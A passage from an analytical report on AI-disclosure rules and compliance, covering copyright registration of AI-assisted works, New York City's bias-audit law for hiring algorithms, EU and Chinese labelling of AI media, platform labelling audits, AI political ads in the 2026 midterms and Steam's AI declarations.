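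The Supreme Court made the first condition harder to prove in *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022). Unicolors, a fabric company, had registered 31 designs in one application, which the rules allowed only if it had published them together. It had offered some of them to particular customers first. The company knew this but argued that it hadn't known it was breaking the rule. The Court held that section 411(b) excuses honest mistakes about the law as well as about the facts. Judges don't have to accept a claim of ignorance, and can consider how complicated the rule was and how experienced the applicant was.

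Many AI users could plausibly plead such a mistake. Allen, who wrote more than 600 prompts, still maintains in court that the picture is his own work. An applicant who sincerely believes the same of their own work, and so leaves AI off the form, has made a mistake of law. A children's author who thinks a few borrowed rhymes are *de minimis* may have made one too. The defence should fail for someone who told a friend in writing that they were leaving out the AI images because the office would exclude them, but few opponents will find such a message. Lauriat and Brauneis think the ruling may have inadvertently encouraged less scrupulous applicants to claim too much.

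The second condition is easy to meet if AI generated the whole work, since the office would have refused to register it. Whether the condition is met is less clear when a work combines human and AI material. If Kashtanova had disclosed the AI images, the office would have registered the rest of the book. A registrant could therefore argue that disclosure would have led to a narrower registration rather than a refusal. The opponent could reply that the office would have refused the broad claim the applicant made.

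The Register's advice in a dispute over a sunroom company's brochure is consistent with both arguments. The designer, Cynthia Foss, had told the U.S. Copyright Office that "all 20 pages of graphics were created only by me", but the company said it had supplied the text, the photographs and an earlier brochure to work from. In the office's *Response of the Register of Copyrights to Request* (2026), the Register advised that the office would not have registered Foss's claim to the artwork had it known this. It would have asked her to clarify what she had contributed, and refused registration if that was only the general layout. It would also have refused the application as a duplicate, because it had already rejected an earlier one.

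The consultation is slow. In Foss's lawsuit, filed in 2020, the sunroom company asked for it in May 2025, Judge Guzman sent the Register the question in January 2026, and the Register replied in March.

The penalty is also much milder than the one for inequitable conduct in patent law, which makes the whole patent unenforceable. An author who loses a registration keeps the copyright in the human parts of the work and may be able to register those and sue again. But the author can't recover statutory damages or legal fees for infringement that began before the new registration, and without those a lawsuit may not be worth bringing. In 1990 a federal judge imposed a harsher penalty, holding a software company's entire copyright unenforceable because it hadn't disclosed that its program derived from a public domain work, but the judge later withdrew the order.

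Knowingly lying on an application is also a crime, with a maximum fine of $2,500. Lauriat and Brauneis cite research that found only two prosecutions between 1999 and 2002 under the section that contains this offence.

The law firm Finnegan advises applicants that honesty is in their interest, because the Copyright Office can cancel a registration and an opponent can challenge it in court. This is good advice for a company that expects to sue over a valuable work, but it matters less to an applicant who only wants a certificate to show to customers or app stores. In the cost model, S is moderate for the company, and p is close to zero for the applicant who only wants a certificate.

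### No ruling yet on hidden AI material

No court appears to have decided a case in 2025 or 2026 based on an applicant's failure to disclose AI material. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Filings Under Section 411* lists 44 replies to courts under section 411(b) since 2009, 14 of them after the AI guidance. Those 14 include the game artwork and brochure cases and a dispute over whether a man was a joint author of the film *Iron Sky*.

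Most AI cases that have reached the courts concern works whose AI content the office already knew about. IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) describes two. Allen is asking a Colorado court to overturn the office's refusal to register his picture, and was still waiting for a ruling in May 2026. The government argues that he could have registered his own Photoshop edits if he had disclaimed the rest. Ankit Sahni sued in May 2026 over an image he made by having AI render his sunset photograph in the style of van Gogh's *Starry Night*. It is hard to say what Sahni should disclaim, because his photograph and the AI's changes are part of the same image.

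A win for either artist could let more AI-assisted work qualify for copyright, which would give applicants less to lose by disclosing their use of AI. It could also make past omissions harder to punish. If a court decides that detailed prompting can count as authorship, some applicants who hid their use of AI will turn out to have claimed only material they authored.

Defendants have a reason to look for hidden AI use, and at least one has argued that a photograph should lose protection merely because AI could have made something similar. Reed Smith's *This Is Not the Defense You're Looking For* reports that a Pennsylvania federal court rejected that argument. A defendant needs evidence that AI did make the work, and will usually have to get it from the owner's files.

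### Seven thousand disclosures

In June 2023, the U.S. Copyright Office knew of fewer than 100 applications for works with AI content. By February 2024, it had examined hundreds and registered "well over 100" (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024). Registrations had passed 6,000 by April 2026 (Schliep, 2026), and in May the Register, Shira Perlmutter, told a Senate subcommittee that there were more than 7,000 (Perlmutter, 2026). All of these applicants had disclaimed the AI material, and she said the office would issue more guidance on disclaimers later in the year.

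The U.S. Copyright Office (2025) issued 415,780 registrations in the 2025 fiscal year. At that pace, it would have issued about 1.3 million between the March 2023 guidance and Perlmutter's testimony, so the 7,000 disclosures imply a disclosure rate of roughly 0.5%. Nearly all of them came after February 2024, so the rate has risen, but AI use has risen too.

Nobody appears to have measured the compliance rate. If 1% of registered works contained enough AI material to require disclosure, about half of the applicants who should have disclosed it did so. If the share was 5%, only about one in nine did. Surveys of how many artists and writers use AI would not establish the compliance rate, because brainstorming and minor edits are exempt, some authors register their own work before adding AI material, and others may not register AI-assisted work at all.

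The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Updated Version of Copyright Registration and Recordations Bulk Dataset* announced a public file of about 22 million registration records, running to June 2025. A researcher could search it for phrases such as "generated by artificial intelligence" to see which kinds of work carry disclosures, though this would miss applicants who only ticked a box. To find applicants who used AI without disclosing it, the researcher would need the works themselves. For books, the researcher could run an AI-text detector on a random sample of deposited copies, as the AACR did with abstracts. Images would be harder, but the researcher could look up works whose makers have publicly credited an AI tool and see how many of their registrations exclude the AI material. That would probably overstate compliance, because people who credit AI in public have less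 reason to hide it from the office. The office could get a better estimate by choosing registrations at random and asking the applicants for their drafts and prompts.

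## New York City's notice law for hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to notify candidates of that use. They must also have an independent auditor test each tool for bias every year and post a summary of the results online. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, call it the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The council passed it in November 2021, and the mayor returned it unsigned (New York City Council, *Local Law No. 144 of 2021*, 2021). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since 5 July 2023.

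The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool favours different racial groups or sexes. If a tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 35/50, or 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, though this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although discrimination laws still apply.

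Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting a year could cost up to $547,500. The law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement, and applicants can't sue under it.

### How employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers software whose scores or recommendations "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", and DCWP's rules define that phrase narrowly. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion.

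Suppose two employers lease the same software for scoring CVs. The first bases 40% of its decision on the score and 30% each on experience and an interview, so the law applies. The second gives the score 35%, the interview 40% and experience 25%, so it needs no audit and doesn't have to notify applicants, even though the software affects their chances almost as much. Applicants can't see these weights, and many hiring managers probably couldn't state them either. Each employer decides whether the law covers its tool, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

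### 18 audits from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices as if they were applying for jobs. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list of 511, most of which had recently hired Cornell graduates. Students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers checked the students' findings, then found two more audits by contacting the employers.

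Eighteen employers (5%) had posted an audit, 13 (3%) had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

The 5% may be too high for ordinary employers, because the researchers had added to their list 14 employers they found in an earlier search for audits. If all 14 stayed on the list, a random draw would pick about 11 of them, leaving seven audits among the other 380 employers, or about 2%. The list also leaned towards professional jobs, so it gives little information about shops or warehouses.

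Neither percentage is a compliance rate, because an outsider cannot distinguish the employers breaking the law from those that are not. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds nothing and cannot tell whether the employer owed anything. An employer with no audit online may not use a hiring tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may never have heard of the law. It may also still be looking for an auditor, have an unpublished audit, or have posted its audit somewhere obscure. The students could also have missed notices sent by email or post, since they never applied for the jobs.

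Even a reliable survey of how many employers use hiring software would not be enough to calculate a compliance rate, because whether the city's law applies depends on how much weight each employer gives the software's score. For journals, researchers can at least estimate AI use from the papers themselves.

Of the 26 employers that completed the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them, but nobody outside those companies can check. One employer reported that it used hiring algorithms elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply with the law, in which case posting no notice would be honest and lawful.

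### Why an employer might hide a poor audit

An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.6 gives rejected applicants and their lawyers a statistic they would otherwise struggle to get, and alerts the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination. If the employer publishes nothing, it risks only a city fine if the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) finds out.

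In the cost model, D is then the extra risk of a lawsuit. Suppose publishing a poor audit adds a 5% chance of a $365,000 settlement, an expected cost of $18,250. Even if the fine for a year-long violation is the maximum of $547,500, staying silent is cheaper unless the chance of having to pay it is above about 3.3%.

The 5% is invented, but the $365,000 is the amount iTutorGroup agreed to pay in 2023 to settle an EEOC case over software that automatically rejected older applicants. Wright and colleagues cite this case to argue that discrimination claims can cost far more than the city's fines, but the settlement was smaller than the maximum fine. Other lawsuits could cost more. Still, employers can save money by staying silent even when the lawsuit would be modest, because they have so little chance of being fined.

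The published results look suspiciously good. Only 13 of the 18 audits were distinct, because some employers had posted identical reports from the same software vendor. Those 13 contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. But auditors told Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, that many of the tools on the market, and possibly most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the results. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that, before their study began, took down an audit showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer may have stopped using the tool in New York, and it did not answer the researchers' questions.

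The auditors' accounts are the best evidence that some employers hide poor results, because auditors see the reports that never appear online. But auditors sell audits, and they do not say how many clients held one back. The published ratios are weaker evidence, because low ratios could be scarce for other reasons. Employers may be more willing to use fairer tools, and DCWP's rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Employers omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for indigenous groups. Ratios for small groups vary widely by chance, so leaving them out would remove some low figures even if every employer published its audit. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot prove that employers are withholding bad results. Auditors could help settle the question by giving researchers anonymised copies of both posted and unposted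 reports.

An employer that posts no audit may not use a covered tool, so applicants have no good reason to assume the worst. This differs from Grossman's example of the apple boxes, in which sellers with good boxes disclose what is in them and buyers assume the worst about the rest. An employer with a poor audit result can also lawfully avoid the law's requirements by giving the tool's score slightly less weight than the interview.

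### What the State Comptroller found

The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published a critical report in December 2025. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes the audit's main test, in which the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies that DCWP had already reviewed. DCWP had found one problem, according to DLA Piper. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data they used and the way companies posted the results. Some companies may account for more than one of the 17.

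DCWP took all 32 companies from lists, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had already published a bias audit. The review therefore did not cover employers that had posted nothing, which gives an employer trying to avoid attention another reason not to publish.

Otherwise DCWP relied mostly on complaints, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's helpline, and 75% of their complaints about hiring tools never reached DCWP. 311 told one caller to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law. The department's website also didn't clearly explain how to file these complaints.

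Fixing the helpline would help only applicants who know they have something to report. If an employer uses a tool without announcing it, a rejected applicant has no way of knowing that software scored them. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely used it.

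DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to depend on complaints. The lack of evidence carries little weight, because a department that looks mainly at published audits and a handful of complaints would see little evidence however many employers were breaking the law. DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking of them, closer reviews of bias audits, and more help from the city's technology office.

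The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection declined to study why so few people complain, to create a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found. The process for finding violations matters most, because it could have reached employers that publish nothing.

### Enforcement in 2026

DCWP has been much more aggressive since January 2026, when Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became its commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has more money, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine outlined an AI strategy in a speech last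 autumn that emphasised enforcing existing laws.

Hiring algorithms do not seem to have been an early priority for the department's new leadership. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), published in April, describes actions over delivery workers' pay and illegal fees at employment agencies, but none under Local Law 144. One of those agencies faces a judgment for more than $2.2 million in civil penalties, so the department can win large penalties. But applicants rejected by an algorithm may not know it exists, unlike an illegal fee they have paid themselves.

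Law firms now warn their clients to expect stricter enforcement. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) advises employers not to mistake quiet enforcement for low risk. These warnings are reasonable, but they come from lawyers who sell compliance advice, and DCWP had refused to set up the searches that stricter enforcement would require. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated tools affect employees, which may at least show how common the tools are.

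The risk of publishing a poor audit may also be falling. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, writes that the Trump administration is attacking the legal principle behind impact ratios, which is that a hiring practice can be unlawful because of its effects even if nobody meant to discriminate. Burrows, a former EEOC chair, opposes the change. If federal regulators bring fewer of these cases, employers have less to fear from a low ratio, although applicants can still sue. Repeating the Cornell search would then be a good test of the perverse incentive, because more poor audits should now appear if fear of federal action was keeping them offline.

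### Whether the notices helped applicants

The law's supporters hoped that applicants would read the notices and audits and avoid employers with biased tools. The Cornell students' experience suggests that few applicants could do this. The students often ran out of time without finding anything, after clicking through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 for an audit. Employers put the documents in website footers, FAQs, drop-down menus and PDFs, often among privacy notices and diversity statements.

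Only 31% of the documents that students recorded as possible audits turned out to be audits. The researchers had told them to record anything plausible, so this figure overstates how confused they were. But the students had an hour of training and knew what they were looking for, unlike most applicants.

Even when found, the documents were not much help. None of the audits explained its figures well enough to guide a decision, and the law doesn't even require an explanation that a lower impact ratio means a bigger gap between groups. Only three notices mentioned what data the tool collected and used. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law didn't cover its tool. Several apparent notices only stated that the employer didn't use automated tools or didn't rely on them alone, though not relying on them alone isn't enough to exempt an employer from the law.

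Even an applicant who understood an audit could do little with it. The notice must explain how to request an alternative, but employers don't have to grant one unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability. Applicants also can't compare the tool with an employer's human recruiters, who may be more biased, because employers don't publish impact ratios for them. The students didn't apply for the jobs, so the study can't show whether any notice changed a real applicant's decision, but it does show that most applicants would struggle to get the information they need to make one.

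### Rules that leave employers less choice

Wright and colleagues propose extending the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer gives the result, so the two employers with the same CV software would have the same duties. They also propose requiring employers to send audits in a standard format to a central public collection.

The city could also require every employer advertising a job there to state whether it uses scoring software, much as one Colorado judge requires an answer about AI in every filing. Anyone could then see when an employer had broken the rule by not answering, and DCWP could check suspicious answers against employers' contracts with software vendors.

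Connecticut and Illinois have designed their notice laws differently. From October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to notify applicants and employees about automated tools but not to audit the tools for bias. Employers won't have to publish the statistic they fear most, so they should have less reason to avoid honest notices. But the duty applies only when the tool's output is a "substantial factor" in the decision, so employers will again judge for themselves whether they owe a notice. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to notify employees when they use AI for hiring, promotion and similar decisions, whatever weight they give it. Employers there have far fewer legal ways to avoid giving notice, but the state has postponed the rules on what the notices must contain and how employers must deliver them.

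## Labels on AI-made media, games and political advertisements

Labels on videos, games and campaign advertisements are seen by anyone who comes across them, often for only a few seconds, whereas New York's employers had to notify job applicants, who had a decision to make and some reason to look at the notices. The person responsible for attaching a label also usually wants the audience to believe, buy or vote for something. The European Union and China both require labels on AI-generated media and divide the duty between the companies that supply AI tools and the people who publish the results.

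### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Under Article 50, a company that provides a generative AI system must put a machine-readable mark on the system's output, such as metadata or an invisible watermark. A person or organisation that uses the system must visibly disclose any deepfake. The Act defines deepfakes as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. An AI-generated cartoon dragon and a fake war video therefore both need the machine-readable mark, but only the war video needs a visible label.

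The exceptions are broad. The marking requirement doesn't cover tools that only help with standard editing. Publishers of obviously satirical, artistic or fictional works can disclose the use of AI in a way that doesn't spoil the display of the work. Publishers must also disclose the use of AI to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. New York similarly lets lawyers use AI without disclosing it if they check the result.

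The exception for private individuals may matter most. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, point out that the Act exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, which could include a large share of social media users. Someone who posts a fake flood video as a hobby may not have to label it, however many people watch it.

In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk AI, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the substance of the transparency duties didn't change. They have applied since 2 August 2026. Companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to Usercentrics' *The EU AI Act Deal*. According to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and nobody has to label older content.

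In June, the European Commission published a code of practice that sets out practical steps for meeting these duties and includes a standard set of EU icons. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) describes the code as voluntary but likely to become a reference point for proving compliance.

Article 50 doesn't require social media platforms to label anything. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce the risks they create, and lists prominent markings on deepfakes as one way to do it. In its guidance, the Commission clearly expects these markings, but a platform that leaves a deepfake unlabelled has not automatically broken either law.

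### China's labelling measures

China places much more specific duties on platforms. Its Measures for the Identification of AI-Generated and Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, require AI services to add a hidden label to each file's metadata, recording that AI made the content and which company supplied the tool. Content that could confuse the public also needs a label that people can see or hear.

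Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and, if they find one, tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the uploader declares AI use, platforms must describe the content as possibly AI-generated. If the uploader declares nothing but platforms detect traces of AI, they must describe the content as suspected of being AI-generated. Viewers therefore learn how good the evidence is, which they couldn't learn from a single "AI" label.

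The measures also require uploaders to declare AI content, and forbid anyone to maliciously delete, forge or hide the labels. However, a user can ask an AI service for a file without the visible label, provided the user accepts responsibility for labelling and the service keeps a log for at least six months. Officials could later use that log to identify who received the file.

### How a mark reaches a platform and gets lost

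A platform can learn that a post contains AI-made material in two main ways. The uploader can switch on a label, which depends on the uploader's honesty and memory, or the tool that made the file can add a mark that the platform reads.

The best-known marking standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a tool using the standard records where a file came from, how it was edited and whether AI was involved. The tool ties these statements to the file cryptographically and signs them, so that software can later check who made them. But a screenshot is a new file without the statements, and re-encoding a video or uploading it to most websites also removes them, so a missing record doesn't show whether AI was involved.

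Platforms cause much of this loss. When Rijsbosch and colleagues posted AI-made files on four platforms and downloaded them again, most of the original marks were gone. The marks that survived were those that OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools could still read. Only TikTok consistently added a record of its own AI label to the downloaded file.

Suppose someone makes a video with an AI tool and posts it on X, and a second person downloads it and posts it on Instagram. Instagram may not detect any mark identifying the video as AI-made, and the second person may not know that it is, so the video can go unlabeled even though nobody has lied.

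### Audits that posted AI content

Auditors can test platforms more directly than anyone has tested journals, because they can upload files they know are AI-generated. Indicator, a publication on online deception, did this in autumn 2025 with 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest labelling rate for AI images, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools.

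Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved, but labelling still depended on the tool, the platform and even the upload device. One cause, according to the press standards body IPTC, is that Meta's AI tool recorded its involvement in a metadata field that Instagram recognised in some images, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube failed to recognise some of Meta's images. But LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all of OpenAI's files.

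Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a smaller but broader test on 21 September. They asked ten AI tools for a hyperrealistic image or video of a person walking down a street, posted the 17 files on every platform that accepted their format, and checked for automatic labels after 24 hours. The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%.

| Platform | Labelled, March 2026 | Labelled, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
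| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
| TikTok | about a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| YouTube | about half | 5 of 8 (63%) |

The two audits used different tools, so most of the changes could reflect what the auditors uploaded. Instagram's improvement looks real, though, because in September it labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies whose tools Indicator had used. That result would be very unlikely if Instagram's labelling rate were still 14%.

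Many of the remaining failures were avoidable, since 15 of the 17 files carried a machine-readable mark. TikTok says it reads C2PA metadata, but it labelled neither of the OpenAI files, though both contained it. Many AI companies were still in their grace period under Article 50, so repeating the test in 2027 would be a fairer measure of the law.

But these tests also favor the platforms, because the auditors left every mark in place. Someone trying to pass off a fake as real would have a reason to remove the marks first.

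### Deepfakes that other people posted

To study real posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched the same four platforms for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and for a few words about AI. They collected 10,722 posts and examined 500 by hand. Among the 400 posts from the searches on risky subjects, they found 43 deepfakes, 14 of which (33%) had a platform label. With so few cases, the true share of deepfakes with labels could be from about 20% to 48%.

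At that rate, viewers learn little from a missing label. About 11% of the posts on risky subjects were deepfakes, and the share was still about 8% among those without a label. The experiments on the implied truth effect suggest that some viewers may still find unlabelled posts more believable because other posts carry labels.

The 33% is not a compliance rate, because many of the uploaders may have broken no rule. They may have posted before August 2026, acted in a personal capacity, or used X, which doesn't require creators to label AI content. The researchers may also have missed the most convincing fakes, since they could find no clear sign of AI in five posts that platforms had given AI labels.

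Deepfakes were labelled more often when the researchers found them by searching for words such as "madewithai". People who put such words in a caption have already disclosed the AI, so they have little reason to remove a mark or leave the label off. Labels are most common where they give the audience the least new information, as with authors who declare that they used a chatbot for grammar.

Creators applied roughly 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and TikTok, the two platforms where the researchers could tell who had applied them, so platforms now apply more than half. The platform's share was much smaller in a 2025 study of TikTok accounts run by AI agents, which Rijsbosch and colleagues cite. Creators had labelled 30% of those posts and TikTok only 1%. Rijsbosch and colleagues also cite studies finding that labelled posts can attract less engagement, which gives creators a reason to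 leave labelling to the platform.

A label also has to be where people will see it. Only 60% of the AI labels on Instagram were directly visible, and viewers had to open the post's description to find the rest. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* found that TikTok users often put their disclosures in a long list of hashtags. Like a bias audit in a website footer, such a label may satisfy a rule without informing many people.

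### Political advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October 2026, up from only 33 by May. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that more than 70% of the 220 did not disclose the use of AI. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported after the election that spending on promoting such advertisements had reached $187 million.

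The true rate of non-disclosure is probably higher than the measured rate. The Wesleyan Media Project found advertisements partly by searching for AI disclaimers, according to its September update, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). That method finds disclosed use easily, but finds undisclosed use only if a journalist or researcher notices it. In the same update, the 69% of advertisements without a disclaimer accounted for 78% of the money, so the campaigns that spent most on an advertisement were less likely to disclose.

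Nobody appears to have counted how many of the 220 videos a disclosure law covered, so the compliance rate is uncertain. At most 65 of the videos had a disclosure. If 100 of the 220 needed one and all 65 were among them, compliance would be 65%. If campaigns disclosed at the same rate whether or not a law applied, it would be about 30%.

No federal law requires a disclaimer on political advertisements made with AI. Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026) counts 31 states with election deepfake laws as of June, leaving 19 without one. AI advertisements ran in Kansas and Missouri, where campaigns don't have to tell voters that they used AI (Higginbotham, *No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri*, 2026).

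Even in the other states, the laws mostly concern deepfakes of people, while the Wesleyan count includes any advertisement that AI generated or enhanced. Many restrictions begin only 60 or 90 days before an election, according to FiftyPlusOne. The Express Tribune notes in *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* that many also bind campaigns but not ordinary social media users. The laws frequently exempt satire, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, so a campaign can argue that its deepfake is satire and needs no label.

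A campaign may leave out an AI disclosure even when a law seems to require one. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, released a 43-second video in which AI versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and Mayor Zohran Mamdani stroll through a park and discredit themselves. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) reports that small text throughout the video names Blakeman's campaign as the sponsor, but that the video never mentions AI, although New York law requires political communications to disclose its use. The campaign therefore had room for an AI notice and knew how to add one.

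In July, Blakeman defended his AI advertisements as humorous, according to ABC7 New York's *Bruce Blakeman faces backlash for AI political ads* (2026). The state Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections in August. Campaigns watch each other closely, so in the cost model the chance that somebody notices a missing label (p) is high. But a complaint takes time, and a penalty that arrives after the vote can't undo any effect the advertisement had.

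Oregon's AI disclosure law dates from 2024. Its first test case involves Jonathan Lockwood, who posted a series of AI videos while running for Congress. He lost the primary in May, and OPB (2026) reported in July that the Secretary of State's office was investigating him.

Campaigns can also comply with labels that few viewers notice. The Express Tribune describes a realistic deepfake of a candidate with the words "AI-generated" in easily missed type in the lower right-hand corner. Many states allow such an advertisement to air if it carries a warning. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research in which deepfake videos continued to influence people despite transparency warnings, so even a visible label may not fully correct a false impression.

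Maryland, Minnesota and Texas ban certain election deepfakes, whether or not they are labelled. A ban does not depend on viewers noticing a label, but it gives advertisers no reason to disclose AI use, because a label would help prove the violation. Bans and strict labelling rules also restrict political speech. Courts have struck down laws in California and Hawaii under the First Amendment, according to Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026).

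The Wesleyan researchers could learn much more about compliance by sorting their list by state, date and whether each video depicts a real person. If campaigns disclosed deepfakes far more often where a law required it, the laws would account for some of those disclosures. Campaigns were probably disclosing out of caution or habit if the rates were similar.

### Games on Steam

Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, asks every developer about their use of AI. In 2023 its owner, Valve, rejected some games with AI-generated art because their developers could not show that they had the necessary rights. A developer who answered honestly could therefore lose the chance to sell the game there. In January 2024 Valve began accepting most such games and added questions about AI to the form that developers complete before release.

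Developers had to describe any art, code, sound or other content they had made with AI tools. If a game uses AI to generate content during play, they must also explain how they prevent it from producing anything illegal. Valve shows buyers much of this information on the game's store page.

By July 2025, 7,818 games on Steam, about 7% of the total, had declared AI use, according to a count by the game studio Totally Human Media. Among games released that year, the share was about one in five. This is several times the disclosure rate on medical journals' submission forms, even though buyers who dislike AI can see the declarations on Steam. Neither Steam figure includes games whose developers used AI without declaring it, and the 7% is a share of all games, including many released before Valve began asking about AI.

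Valve's original question was so broad that a studio had to declare AI use if one programmer had used a coding assistant. In January 2026 Valve narrowed it, saying it was not concerned with tools that make development more efficient. Developers now declare AI content that players see or hear, such as artwork, sound, writing and translation. This removes much of the over-disclosure that came with the first version. Because the question changed, a later fall in the disclosure rate would not show that developers had become less honest.

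A developer who omits the declaration faces little risk unless players notice the AI use. In June 2025, players of *The Alters* found a chatbot's reply, beginning with "Sure", on a screen inside the game. The store page had no AI declaration. The developer, 11 bit studios, admitted that it had left the text in by mistake and had also used AI for some last-minute translations, but the game stayed on sale. The studio's AI use came to light only through a careless error, as it did with the Canadian lawyer's invented cases.

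Some developers who declare AI use give almost no detail. After players complained about apparent AI art in *Call of Duty*, Activision added a notice stating only that its team used generative AI tools to help develop some in-game assets. A buyer can't tell from this whether AI made a few icons or most of the artwork.

Tim Sweeney, who runs the rival Epic Games Store, argued in November 2025 that AI notices make no sense in game shops because nearly all future games will involve AI. This is a good objection to the original question, since a notice on every game would help nobody choose, but it is weaker against the narrower one. Some buyers want to pay for human art, and the answer matters to them even if the game plays the same.

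### The case for marks made by tools

A tool adds its mark automatically, whether or not the user fears the disclosure penalty. The mark also correctly labels work by honest people who forget to declare their AI use. Anyone who wants to avoid the label has to remove the mark, which is harder to explain as an oversight than leaving a box unticked.

That last advantage depends on platforms preserving the marks. As long as platforms routinely strip them, an investigator can't tell whether a missing mark means the uploader removed it, another platform did, or no AI was involved. Keeping the marks is technically possible, since TikTok already writes its own labels into downloaded files. The Commission's election guidance also recommends that labels stay with content when people reshare it.

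Platforms may not want to show everything they know. Andy Parsons, who works on the C2PA standard at Adobe, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read the marks but sometimes use them only internally. This fits Wu and colleagues' model of platforms that profit from AI content, but technical problems could also explain it. The improvement on Instagram shows that a platform can fix much of this quickly.

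Even a platform that detected every mark would miss AI-made media that has none. Someone who wants to deceive people can choose a tool that doesn't add marks, and outsiders have few reliable ways to check whether unmarked media is AI-made. In August 2026 Indicator looked for AI detectors at 13 companies, found them at six, and fooled all but one.

Automatic labels can also be wrong, and a creator whose own photograph gets one may have trouble removing it. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that only Pinterest and Vimeo let creators appeal when their work was wrongly labelled as AI-made. Since then, YouTube has allowed creators to remove a label based on its internal detection system, but not one based on a more reliable signal, such as a mark added by the tool that made the content.

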